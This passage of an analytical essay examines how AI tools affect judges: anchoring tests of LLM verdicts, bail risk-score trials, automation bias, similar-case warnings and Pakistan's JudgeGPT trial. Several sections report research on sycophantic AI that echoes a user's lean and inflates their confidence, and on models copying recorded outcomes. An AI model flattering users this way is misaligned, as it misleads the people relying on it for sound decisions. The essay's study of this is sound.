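*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, May 2026) tested how easily a model's verdicts and explanations change when the evidence stays the same. Five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries of the same document. Each model picked the better summary or declared a tie, then explained its verdict. In most of the tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, and the two were usually about equally good. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one judged 94 to be ties and the other 92.

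The researchers then added labels. "True" labels attributed the first summary to a language model and the second to older software that extracts sentences. These were only loosely true, since a language model had written both. "Flipped" labels swapped the two descriptions. "Placebo" labels were credible-looking badges that carried no information. A model that relied only on the texts would give the same verdict whatever the labels.

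To measure anchoring, the researchers compared each set of verdicts with those the model gave without labels. Let F be the increase in verdicts for the summary the label favours, O the increase for the other summary, and T the increase in ties, with any decrease counted as zero. The score is:

anchoring = F ÷ (F + O + T)

A score of 1 means that all the movement was toward the label. The score can be 1 even if very few verdicts moved, so F also matters.

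The researchers tried three prompts. In the first, they asked the model directly for a verdict and a short explanation. In the second, they told it to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the third, which they call Proof-Before-Preference, the model had to write notes on those four criteria, with quotations, before stating any preference. They then told it not to change the notes and to score the summaries from them alone, adding up the scores to reach a verdict. The table gives the range across the five models.

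| Way of asking | Ties without labels | Shift towards the favoured summary with true labels (F) | Verdicts changed when flipped labels were corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 0% | 29–49 points | 76–85% |
| Criteria first | 71–84% | 55–71 points | 76–82% |
| Locked evidence first | 82–94% | 0–1 point | 5–22% |

Placebo labels had a large effect too. With the direct prompt, three of the five models chose the first summary at least 92% of the time, up from 51–55% without labels. Locking the evidence kept the verdicts almost unchanged.

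The model's verdicts shifted towards the label more when the prompt asked it to consider set criteria than with the direct prompt. Part of the reason may be that the criteria prompt began with many more ties, so more verdicts could easily change. Even so, courts should be wary of assuming that a structured template will stop a drafting tool from reasoning backwards from a result, because the tool can fill in the headings for issue, law and application just as readily once it has been given the result.

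The flipped-label results are a problem for the study. The main text reports that the direct prompt produced almost no movement towards the summary those labels favoured. The appendix counts show the models choosing the first summary in 75–100% of cases under flipped labels, which the appendix describes as strong anchoring. If the experiment did swap the labels, the models were moving towards the first summary whichever label it carried. That would still be an irrational response to the labels, but not deference to their content.

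The measure of explanations is also doubtful. The researchers report that explanations changed by 0.75–0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the verdict stayed the same. Two unrelated texts would score roughly 0.5 on their formula, so these explanations would have to differ more than unrelated texts do. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount, which the paper also defines. A simpler test is easier to interpret. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, 30–55% of the explanations under the direct prompt matched that cue, against 15–26% with locked evidence.

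These tests favor the locked-evidence method, because it produced many ties and a tie was usually the right answer. But Judge Brandt has to decide for one side. The study also covers only summaries and gives no confidence intervals. Its models chose their own verdicts, whereas a tool that drafts to instruction is given the verdict.

The order of work is still worth borrowing. Before she enters a result, Judge Brandt could have the tool list the passages that support waiver and those that undermine it, and save that list. If the draft reasons then left out the four days Pellow had in which to write, she could see the omission by comparing the draft with the list.

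### Clerks, responsibility and appeals

Judges asked other people to draft their reasons long before AI. A judge may tell a law clerk that the claim succeeds and ask for a draft, which puts the clerk in much the same position as the tool. The US federal judge Xavier Rodriguez wrote in Judicature that he is interested in testing AI in his chambers to summarise evidence, draft factual findings and review the chambers' own work. If it is acceptable for a clerk to draft reasons for a result the judge has already chosen, it is unacceptable for software to do so only if the software's drafting has some further fault.

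The main difference between a clerk and drafting software is probably that a clerk can tell the judge that the judgment "won't write", meaning that the reasons don't support the chosen result. Schlegel's clerk did something similar when she told him that the matter was moot. A judge may also suspect a problem when a clerk struggles with a draft for two days, but gets no such hint from software that finishes in five minutes. However, clerks depend on their judges for references and careers, so some surely keep quiet and write what the judge wants. A judge might learn more about a draft's problems from a tool that listed its weakest points than from a nervous clerk.

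Judges also remain responsible for the text, according to Zhao Juhua, president of the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court, who says in the Newsgd article that they review and modify what the AI generates. This responsibility gives a judge a reason to read the draft carefully, but she has little time to do so. A Shenzhen judge handles 744 cases a year, or about three every working day, and pressure from court management can make it even harder to stop and rethink one.

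Clearer reasons can also help the losing party. If the judgment states that the supplier waived the clause "by sending its engineer", the supplier can appeal on the ground that nobody with authority did so. Without the tool, a busy judge might have written two lines of standard wording that would be much harder to challenge. In many ordinary cases, it is therefore unfair to compare the tool's reasons with ones a judge has carefully written by hand. However, an appeal court largely reviews the reasons on the page. If the judge decided for Pellow because she found the supplier's witness evasive, and the tool produced an argument about the purpose of notice clauses, the supplier would be appealing against a ground that had little to do with the decision.

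The benefit of judges writing their own reasons is also easy to overrate. The evidence that drafting changes their minds comes largely from their own accounts, which give little indication of how often this happens or whether the second thoughts were better. In the invented figures above, Judge Brandt is unconvinced by 18 of her handwritten drafts, 10 for wrong results and 8 for right ones. If she reversed herself every time, she would correct 10 errors and introduce 8, and her accuracy would rise only from 80% to 82%.

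More generally, if h is the share of her leans that are right, reversing after a failed draft improves her accuracy only when wrong results fail more than h ÷ (1 − h) times as often as right ones. At 80% accuracy, they must fail more than four times as often. She would do better to treat a failed draft as a reason to reread the file. Even so, the gain might be only a few cases in a hundred, which an experiment with judges could easily miss. That may be one reason Liu and Li's results were mixed.

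## When the judge defers to the tool, or to the superior behind it

Even a tool that always echoed Judge Brandt would do little harm if she ignored it. Most of the field evidence on judges comes from bail and sentencing in the United States, where judges often reject a machine's advice. Discussions of automation bias, however, usually assume that a judge would rely on it too much.

The tools in these studies are risk scores, formulas that estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit another crime. A risk score does not change with the judge's opinion, so the studies show how far judges defer to a tool that does not adjust to them.

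### Bail hearings in Dane County

The first randomised field trial of a risk score's effect on judicial decisions took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. At an arrested person's first hearing, a judicial officer called a commissioner decides whether the person must deposit cash to go free before trial (cash bail) or can leave on a "signature bond", which requires no payment. The county's tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses nine facts about the person's age and criminal history to score the risk of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, commissioners received the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of hearings.

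In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 of the cases. The software calculated a recommendation for every case, so they could compare the recommendation with the commissioner's decision even when the commissioner had not seen it.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Tool favoured cash bail and the commissioner ordered it | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
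| Tool favoured a signature bond and the commissioner ordered it | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| Decision differed from the tool's recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk tools, report that judges who saw the advice followed it 70% of the time, which would mean that they rejected about 30% of recommendations. The trial's counts show that the 30% figure belongs to the hearings where the recommendation was hidden and there was nothing to reject. It measures how often the tool and the commissioner would have disagreed anyway. The better measure of deference is the share of those disagreements that disappears when the advice is shown. If d₀ is the rate of disagreement without the advice and d₁ the rate with it, then:

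deference = (d₀ − d₁) ÷ d₀ = (30.1 − 24.5) ÷ 30.1 ≈ 0.19

Showing the recommendation therefore reduced disagreements by about a fifth on net, though it may have moved a few decisions away from the recommendation. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that the lawyers on both sides also saw the recommendation, so some of the change may have come through their arguments.

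In the trial's final report, Griffin and colleagues describe the overall shift as modest but give an example of a larger one. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 58% received a signature bond when the recommendation was hidden and 45% when it was shown. Close cases may be especially open to influence. At one hearing that PBS Wisconsin describes, the prosecution asked for $300 in cash and the defence for a signature bond. The deciding official called it "a close call" and followed the assessment.

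The recommendations did not make the decisions better or worse. People committed new crimes before their cases ended in 28% of cases with the recommendation and 27% without it, and there was no significant change in missed court dates or days in jail. Griffin and colleagues suspect that the tool was poor at telling risky people from safe ones. They also estimate that the choice of bail would change the behaviour of only about 5% of arrested people. This makes the trial a weak test of whether deference does harm, because bad advice about bail can't raise the crime rate by much if bail hardly affects whether people offend. Bad advice may still mean that someone has to pay $500 in bail.

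Ben-Michael and colleagues asked whether the decisions were accurate, meaning that cash bail went to people who would have misbehaved on a signature bond and not to others. Nobody can observe how a person who received cash bail would have behaved without it. Randomisation partly solves this problem. The two groups of cases are alike on average, so the researchers could calculate the difference in their error rates without knowing either rate. They found no significant difference. They could also put limits on how the tool would have performed alone, and it would have ordered unnecessary cash bail more often than the commissioner did. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts, was too harsh in the same way. The best rule they found was to show the tool's advice only when several risk scores were high, which would have cut errors by only about one percentage point.

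### What an override does and does not show

Other field studies also find that judges use risk scores selectively. Virginia introduced a score for felony sentencing in 2003, partly to keep low-risk people out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the score but systematically departed from its recommendations. The score produced no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. An earlier version of the study reported longer sentences for defendants with high scores and shorter ones for those with low scores. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time, the opposite of what we would expect if they were becoming more deferential.

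Virginia's judges weren't necessarily wise to depart from the advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that a defendant's age, marital status, job and race predicted when they would do so, and that the deviations were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random choices. In a later version of that study, which covered 62 judges, the minority who beat the algorithm were less likely to release defendants with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The others were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an address does little to predict whether someone will misbehave.

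These findings rule out the simplest account of automation bias, in which the judge signs whatever the software produces. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute likewise says that research on risk tools tends to assume uncritical reliance without evidence. But an override only shows that the judge rejected the advice in that case. In Dane County, the commissioner rejected almost a quarter of the recommendations shown and still moved towards the tool in other cases. It is also unclear whether a careful judge should override more often. The judges studied by Angelova and colleagues would mostly have done better by deferring, while Dane County's commissioner was more accurate than the tool.

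An override rate would be even harder to interpret for a tool that follows the judge's lean. In the earlier example, an independent tool challenged 29 of Judge Brandt's 100 leans, and a tool with a lean-following rate of 0.5 challenged 14.5. If she never changed her mind, her court's managers would record twice as many overrides with the independent tool. They might conclude that she was relying too much on the lean-following tool, although she had not deferred to either.

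Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They think the declining use of these tools in Virginia should calm fears of automation bias. Their conclusion is reasonable for risk scores, though it depends on a few strong studies. An earlier review they cite pooled 22 studies and found a fall in imprisonment, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

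It is much less reassuring about the software Judge Brandt uses, and the review deliberately excludes legal research and drafting tools. A judge can easily compare a risk score with her own impression, but a memo gives her authorities she may not know and sentences she can paste into a judgment. If she rejects the memo, she has to do that work again. US federal judges have already had to withdraw rulings because nobody caught errors that AI had introduced.

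### Wrong advice, before and after

Judges may defer more when they see the tool's answer before forming a view. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this with a design that imitates RisCanvi, which rates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. Officials there see the system's rating first and then confirm or change it. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The low disagreement rate could reflect rubber-stamping, but as in Dane County, measuring how much the officials defer would also require knowing what they would have decided without the rating.

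In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the defendant's probability of guilt as high or low. It was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. Half the participants saw the AI's rating before giving their own, and the other half gave their own first. In the third case, 36.8% of those who had already seen the wrong rating judged correctly, compared with 66.2% of those who had not.

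The second group then saw the wrong rating too and could confirm or change their answer. Only 43.2% then answered correctly, compared with 34.2% of the first group at the same stage, and the difference was not statistically significant. So committing to a view first made people's initial answers more accurate but did not reliably protect their final answers from the wrong rating.

Only 25 of the 150 people gave the AI's wrong answer, while 67 chose "medium" probability, the only other wrong option. For most people who went wrong, the bad advice created doubt about a case that the witness statements made fairly clear. Researchers who count only full agreement with a tool will miss this kind of influence. A judge who had been sure that the notice clause barred Pellow's claim might not switch sides after reading a bad memo, but she might press the parties to settle or cut the damages.

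A second experiment with 260 people, nine cases and a scale from 0 to 100 gave similar results. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who had seen the AI's rating put the probability of guilt at 28 on average, compared with 18 among those who hadn't. When the witnesses pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the averages were 71 for those who had seen the rating and 80 for those who hadn't. After both groups had seen the AI's ratings, about 30% of each group judged all three misleading cases correctly.

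None of the participants took part as a judge, and only 12 in the first experiment had any work or study experience related to justice. Agudo and colleagues defend their choice of participants by citing research in which lay people and professionals responded to such tools in similar ways. A judge's training and duty to give reasons might help her resist a tool's wrong answer. But she also has far more cases, and they are usually less clear than the ones in the experiments, which the researchers deliberately made easy. The experiments are good evidence that a machine's wrong answer can unsettle a sound first impression, but weaker evidence of how often this happens in court.

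### The loop of lean and confidence

Agudo and colleagues' invented system had no information about the participants' views, whereas a chat tool may repeat the judge's own lean back to her and make her more confident in it. This can happen again when Judge Brandt's next message states her view more firmly and includes the tool's best argument, because the tool then has a stronger opinion to agree with and its own words to build on.

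Her confidence can grow quickly if she treats every answer as independent. In the worked example, her leans are right in 80 of 100 cases, so the odds that any one of them is right are 4 to 1. A tool with an accuracy of a, whose answers really were independent, would multiply those odds by a ÷ (1 − a) each time it agreed. After n agreements, the odds would be:

h ÷ (1 − h) × [a ÷ (1 − a)]ⁿ

With h = 0.8 and a = 0.85, a second agreement raises the chance that she is right from 95.8% to 99.2%. But if the tool always follows her, the chance stays at 80% however often she asks. After the second answer, she would think she was wrong in about one in 130 such cases, when she was actually wrong in one in five. Few judges do this calculation, but a judge who asks twice and feels reassured both times makes much the same mistake.

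Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how an AI's agreement affects people's confidence. In two experiments, participants received either agreeable or less agreeable AI responses about a personal conflict. In the first, 804 people read about someone else's conflict and answered from that person's point of view. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds.

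The agreeable AI made people feel more in the right, by about two points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and one point in the second. It also made them less willing to apologise or put things right. They still rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Controlling for personality and attitudes to AI hardly changed the effects. The agreeable AI also mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain why people felt surer of themselves.

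For Judge Brandt, the other person would be the supplier. If the tool's answer barely discusses the supplier's case, she may feel more certain because she has less to weigh against her view. The tool's sycophancy could also make her more prone to automation bias, because if she comes to trust the tool for agreeing with her, she may check it less carefully when it later gives her a wrong authority.

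These experiments probably overstate how much agreement alone raises confidence. In the first, the less agreeable response sided with the online readers who thought the person was in the wrong, so the gap combines the effects of support and criticism. A third group with no AI would have separated the two. The participants were also judging themselves or standing in for someone whose conduct was in question, and people have strong reasons to think well of their own behaviour. A judge has less at stake in Pellow's claim, although she may grow attached to a view once she has stated it in court.

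There is some evidence that people defer more readily to advice they already favour. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which participants followed a risk score more when it rated a Black defendant as high-risk or a white one as low-risk. If judges treat a tool's memo in the same way, a high override rate would not be very reassuring, because they would be overriding the advice that challenged them. No study has yet followed judges from a stated lean, through a tool's answer, to a more confident ruling. Litigation can also interrupt that process, since the supplier's lawyer will argue the other side whether or not the tool does.

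### Following the tool for cover

A judge may follow a tool she doesn't especially trust because it protects her from blame. Kentucky provides unusually good evidence of this. Its bail judges already received each defendant's risk score, which came from a short list of questions worth up to 24 points in total (listed by the Minneapolis Fed). In June 2011 they also began to receive recommendations, but only for defendants whose scores fell below a cut-off, according to the research summary in Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023).

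Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the prediction behind it. For cases near the margin, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40%. The judges could already see the score, so the recommendation gave them no new prediction about the defendant. Albright suggests that it made mistakes less damaging to the judges, because if a released defendant commits a serious crime, the judge can point to the recommendation they followed.

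That explanation also fits a study of judicial elections, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*. Judges facing a competitive re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Rates of misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Being seen to ignore the algorithm had become riskier for the judges, though its accuracy presumably had not improved.

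These results are larger than those in Dane County, and they suggest that it matters who backs the advice. If Judge Brandt follows her court's tool because she would have to justify a departure to the court's leaders, telling her to think critically about AI will do little to relieve that pressure.

### Warnings from the court's own records

Chinese courts have built this kind of supervision into some of their software. Similar-case systems find past cases that resemble the one before the judge and show how they ended. Deviation-warning systems extract features such as the charge, the sum of money involved and whether the defendant confessed, work out the usual range of outcomes, and flag a draft judgment that falls outside it. Some versions also alert the judge's division head or court president.

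In China, how freely a judge can depart from a past decision depends on which decision the search system finds. Guidance issued by the Supreme People's Court in 2020 requires judges to search for similar cases in certain situations, such as when there is no settled rule or when a court leader asks for a search. If the search finds one of the Supreme People's Court's guiding cases, the judge should follow it unless a newer law or guiding case has displaced it. The judge may use other rulings as a reference. In 2022, the South China Morning Post reported a stricter practice, in which judges had to consult AI in every case and give written reasons for rejecting its recommendation.

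The Supreme People's Court set limits on judicial AI in December 2022. The software may not decide cases in a judge's place, its output is for reference only, and judges may stop using it at any time. Like the Shenzhen guidelines, these limits protect the judge's formal power to decide, but disagreeing with the software can still take more work than agreeing. Suppose a judge with Shenzhen's average of 744 cases a year received a warning in a tenth of them and took half an hour to explain each departure from the usual range. She would spend about 37 hours a year on explanations, and could avoid almost all of that work by moving her drafts into the range.

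There are good reasons for such warnings. People with the same claim should not get different results because they drew different judges, and an unexplained outlier can be a sign of carelessness or corruption. But a warning based on results doesn't distinguish a judge's mistake from an unusual case. It can also strengthen the pattern it is based on. Suppose suppliers won 80 of the last 100 disputes over notice clauses. The system flags judges who would find for the customer, and half of them change their result. Suppliers then win 90 of the next 100 disputes and 95 of the 100 after that. The court's records now appear to show a firm rule, although no judge has given a new reason for it.

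Brazil has also centralised its court tools, but around precedents that the law already requires judges to consider. The Supreme Federal Court's VICTOR system checks whether incoming appeals raise an issue that the court has selected as important beyond the individual case. The Superior Court of Justice uses a system called Athos to group similar appeals so that it can settle them with a single ruling. The National Council of Justice, which oversees court administration, runs a shared platform for AI models called Sinapses. If one of these systems assigned a case to the wrong group, a judge might apply a precedent that did not fit, and the same error could affect many courts.

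The two countries also differ in whom the judge must answer to. Under Brazil's 2015 civil procedure code, a judgment is not properly reasoned if it ignores a precedent a party has relied on, unless the judge shows that the case is different or that the precedent has been overtaken. Those reasons go in the judgment, where the losing party can read and challenge them. An explanation that goes only to a court's managers gives the parties nothing to appeal against, and the managers may care more about consistent figures than about Pellow's engineer.

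### Precedent and copied outcomes

When a tool retrieves past cases, the model reads both their facts and their results. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, published in November 2026, tested how much the results alone affect a new decision. It used 65 refund, warranty and claim requests under the policies of nine companies and agencies, selected because the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had decided each one both ways. In one, a guest wanted money back from Airbnb because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. The policy covered an advertised amenity that didn't work but not a minor inconvenience.

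For each request, the researchers showed the models three past cases that were near-copies of it, with a few facts changed so that the policy clearly called for either approval or denial. Changing only the recorded outcomes of all three cases from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points on average. The rate rose by 28.2 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 23.3 for GPT-6 Luna and 11 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The researchers detected no positive effect for the largest Claude and GPT models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, or for the mid-sized GPT-6.1 Terra.

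Some of this movement could be proper respect for precedent. If a higher court has dismissed a claim stronger than Pellow's, perhaps because the supplier's director had promised in person to pay, Judge Brandt has a good reason to dismiss his weaker one. If the higher court dismissed a claim in which nobody visited the cold room, she can distinguish that case, because Pellow has a fact in his favour that the earlier claimant lacked. A tool that copies outcomes would lean towards dismissal in both cases. DeepSeek's approval rates show some proper use of precedent and some copying of outcomes.

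| Recorded outcome of the past cases | Past cases stronger than the request | Past cases weaker than the request |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| Not shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Denied | 6.4% | 32.1% |

When stronger past cases had failed, approvals fell from 34.6% to 6.4%, and when weaker ones had succeeded, approvals rose from 58.5% to 76.7%. A lawyer could defend both changes. But approvals also fell from 58.5% to 32.1% when weaker cases had failed, which looks like copying, since the failure of a weaker case is hardly a reason to refuse a stronger one. The comparison with legal reasoning is only approximate, because some of the past cases depended on a different rule from the request and the model was told to apply the written policy. Also, a mistaken ruling by a higher court may still bind Judge Brandt, unlike a mistaken refund decision, which has no authority over the next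 one.

Warnings reduced the effect of past outcomes on DeepSeek's decisions but did not remove it. Telling DeepSeek that past decisions might have been recorded wrongly cut the effect from 39 points to 22, and telling it not to rely on them at all cut the effect to 29. The effect persisted when a keyword search chose the past cases from a store of 780. Reversing every outcome in the store moved DeepSeek's decisions 25 points towards the reversed outcomes, or 16 points when the store held no near-copies of the request. A court that has recorded a run of wrong results could therefore carry them into later decisions through its tool without anyone intending it.

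When past cases were shown without outcomes, all six Claude and GPT models, including those that resisted the outcomes, approved fewer requests after seeing stronger cases than after seeing weaker ones, perhaps because the stronger cases made the request look poor by comparison. Three people independently judged a sample of the requests using the written policy. GPT-6.1 Sol matched their consensus in about 95% of its decisions when it saw no past cases. When the search supplied similar cases with the correct outcomes, its agreement with them fell by 15 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's fell by 20. For these models and requests, a similar-case search made the answers worse even when the records were correct.

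The effect of outcomes was much smaller, about 6 points, when the past cases resembled a different request under the same policy. Many real precedents are no closer than that, so the effect may be smaller than the headline figure when a tool works on an unusual contract dispute. Near-copies are common in high-volume work such as consumer loans and traffic offences, which is also where courts most want automation. The experiment did not tell the model who had made the recorded decisions, so it can't show whether a model would give a supreme court's ruling more weight than one by a judge in the next courtroom, as a court's tool would have to do.

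## What court deployments have measured

Bail risk scores do not adapt to the judge, and most experiments on sycophancy do not involve judges. Several court systems have now given chat tools to working judges, and Pakistan's randomised which judges got access.

### The JudgeGPT trial

Pakistan has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people, and its trial courts had about 1.86 million cases pending in 2024. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report on JudgeGPT, a chatbot for those courts that they built with the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains the country's judges. They randomly assigned 1,559 volunteers, about half of all trial judges, to three groups.

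| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in judicial work |
| Access with general training | 180 | Yes | Law and technology in general |
| Control | 182 | No | Law and technology in general |

The groups differ in size because demand was high and the academy asked for more judges to get the targeted course. The judges taking that course started in three waves, in March 2024, September 2024 and February 2025. The other two groups started with the last wave.

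JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. When a judge types a request, the software turns it into keywords and uses them to search 129,235 documents, nearly all of them Pakistani judgments. It then adds the ten best-matching passages to the request, and the model's answer cites them in footnotes that the judge can open.

A judge's lean can enter the results through those search terms. One judge asked for precedents for dismissing an injunction application. A keyword search on that request will tend to find dismissals, even if the model has no bias toward agreeing with the judge.

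The system prompt describes the model as "a helpful legal assistant helping a Pakistan judge in all of his/her work". Its instructions are to rely on current Pakistani law and the material supplied, and to cite only cases from that material. This should reduce invented citations, but the published wording includes no instruction to look for opposing authority or to point out when the judge seems to be wrong. Because the prompt identifies every user as a judge, any authority effect would be present in every conversation.

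### Cases, appeals and writing

Districts where first-wave judges made up a larger share of the bench closed more cases in 2024. In the median district, where that share was about 20%, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's total. Appeals per closed case fell by less than 1%.

The written judgments also seemed slightly better. Mehmood and colleagues collected about 4,000 of them and used GPT-5-mini to compare each judge's earlier and later work. The model rated the later judgment better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers compared 90 pairs without knowing which judgment came first. Their choices matched the model's 71% of the time and each other's 73% of the time.

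The 6.3% figure is less reliable than a randomised trial's result would normally be. The trial randomised which volunteers started in March 2024, but not how many judges volunteered in each district. According to its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, 979 judges signed up for the first draw and 492 of them had to wait until September. A district with many first-wave judges probably had many second-wave judges too, and perhaps court leaders who were keen on reform. Trial courts across the country also closed 50% more cases in 2024 than in 2023, a much larger change than the estimated effect.

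The size of the effect is also hard to believe. The researchers calculated that each judge with JudgeGPT and targeted training closed about 38 more cases a month, on top of the usual 115. But from March to August 2024, each registered account averaged only about ten conversations a month, so each conversation would have had to produce almost four extra closed cases on average. A judge might reuse one good template in many routine orders, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole increase.

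The data may also contain an error, because the summary statistics list the share of treated judges in a district as averaging 1.68 and reaching 48, and a share cannot exceed 1. If those values went into the main calculation, a few districts could have driven the result. The estimate stayed positive when the researchers left out one region at a time, and also when they replaced the share with the logarithm of the number of treated judges, though it was then much less precise. They had not preregistered case closures or appeals as primary outcomes. JudgeGPT may well have saved judges time, but the 6.3% estimate is too uncertain to use in planning a court's budget.

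The evidence on writing is weaker still. Judges supplied the judgments as part of their coursework, the comparison covers only 259 judges, and a joint test of the two JudgeGPT groups could not rule out that the tool had no effect on quality. A GPT model may also rate prose more highly when another GPT model helped to write it. The control group was not free of AI either, since 55% of its members said they used it in their judicial work at least once a week.

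### What the judges asked for

The platform stores the judges' chats, so the trial is unusually informative about how judges use such a tool. Mehmood and colleagues had a language model sort the chats by task. The table gives each task's average share across 805 judges.

| What the judge asked JudgeGPT to do | Average share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Explain a point of law or procedure | 39.7% |
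| Improve existing text | 16.7% |
| Write new text | 15.2% |
| Find statutes or cases | 11.8% |
| Help decide the outcome of a case | 7.8% |
| Summarise or answer questions about a document | 4.2% |
| Criticise reasoning or arguments | 1.5% |

Judges asked for help with the outcome about five times as often as they asked for criticism. Just over half asked about an outcome at least once, and at least half never asked for criticism.

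The researchers also sorted conversations by the role the judge gave the tool. In 18.1% of them, on average, the judge handed over a substantial part of the work, such as choosing the result or writing the reasons, with little guidance beyond the facts. They call this "substantive AI delegation". In another 17.2%, the judge had already settled the substance and wanted the tool to write or edit the text.

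Asking JudgeGPT to decide a case carries a different risk from telling it what the decision is. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business, gave both accounts, and asked how the case should be decided. That request contains no obvious lean for the tool to follow, so the main danger is automation bias. Another judge told JudgeGPT to rewrite an order to stress a cut-off date and highlight that the court could no longer hear the suit. The tool should follow that instruction, but it is unlikely to flag the error if the cut-off date does not apply.

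Targeted training led judges to use JudgeGPT more, and for different tasks. After 40 weeks, they had sent more than 200 prompts each on average, compared with fewer than 50 for judges with general training. They used it relatively more for improving text and summarising, and relatively less for open legal questions, where the course had warned that invented answers were a particular risk. They also seem to have become more likely to make the decision themselves and have the tool carry it out.

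Mehmood and colleagues welcome this shift because it keeps the judge in charge and uses the model for tasks it does well. The shift probably reduces the harm from bad legal advice, but it also brings Pakistani judges closer to the practice in Shenzhen, where judges choose the result before the software writes the reasons. If a judge asks only for better wording, the tool has little opportunity to challenge her decision.

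Use of JudgeGPT has since fallen, from 692 people in March 2025 to 234 of 1,531 registered users by May 2026. Some users may have moved to newer tools, in which case the stored chats no longer cover all their AI use.

### Why an echo could produce the same results

The trial's main findings are what we would expect if JudgeGPT had always agreed with the judge. She would have reached the same results as before, so the appeal rate would probably have stayed about the same. She might also have worked faster and explained her decisions more clearly.

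A tool that did correct judges might lower their appeal rates only slightly. In the earlier worked example, 80 of Judge Brandt's 100 leans are right, and an independent tool challenges 17 of her wrong leans and 12 of her right ones. Suppose she changes her mind after half of the justified challenges and a quarter of the mistaken ones. She would then decide 85.5 of the 100 cases correctly. If losing parties appeal 4% of wrong decisions and 1.4% of right ones, her appeal rate would fall by 1.4 per 1,000 cases, from 19.2 to 17.8.

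The actual average in the Pakistani data was 19.4 per 1,000. For a district where every judge had JudgeGPT and targeted training, the trial's 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.8 to a rise of 0.1. That range includes both no change, as expected from a tool that only repeats the judge's view, and the drop of 1.4 from a tool that corrected more than a quarter of the judge's errors. The example is also generous in assuming that the judge seeks a second opinion in every case.

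The appeals data also cover only appeals to other judges within the district courts. Appeals to the High Courts, and the share of rulings those courts reverse, may take years to show up.

Writing scores also cannot show whether an AI tool deferred to the judge's lean. GPT-5-mini compared judgments for clarity, presentation of the facts, legal reasoning and overall quality. It was given the judgments but not the case files, so it could not check whether a judge had left out the losing side's best point. Both drafts for Pellow's case would probably score well, although they reach opposite results.

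### How the stored chats could test for deference

Researchers could use the chats they already have to measure how often JudgeGPT follows a judge's lean. So far they have classified only the judges' prompts, not JudgeGPT's replies, and their categories do not record whether a prompt reveals a lean.

Researchers could start with conversations about the outcome of a particular case. JudgeGPT had handled 135,021 conversations by May 2026, and around 10,000 of them may be of this kind if heavy users asked about outcomes as often as light users. People would read a sample and mark which result, if any, the judge seemed to favour. The researchers would then replay each request with the lean removed and again with it reversed, and compare the answers.

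In the first set of replays, the model should receive the same ten passages every time, so that only the lean changes. In a second set, the software should search again for each version. The difference between the two sets would show how much of the effect comes from the search terms. With 1,000 requests, the margin of error on the lean-following rate would be about six percentage points at most. Running JudgeGPT has cost an average of 58 cents per conversation, so 3,000 replays would cost about $1,700, plus the time of the people marking the answers.

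Researchers could gather some evidence from the existing conversations, without replays. Conversations averaged 2.8 prompts, so there should be many in which a judge objected to the first answer. Researchers could pick out the objections that added no fact or argument and count how often JudgeGPT reversed its answer.

OpenAI may have retired the exact models that the judges used, which would prevent an exact replay of their chats, though courts would learn more about the tools they could buy today from replays on a current model. Privacy is also an obstacle, because the chats contain details of real disputes, and matching them to final rulings would mean identifying parties who, unlike the judges, had no choice about being included in the trial of the AI tool.

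### England and Wales

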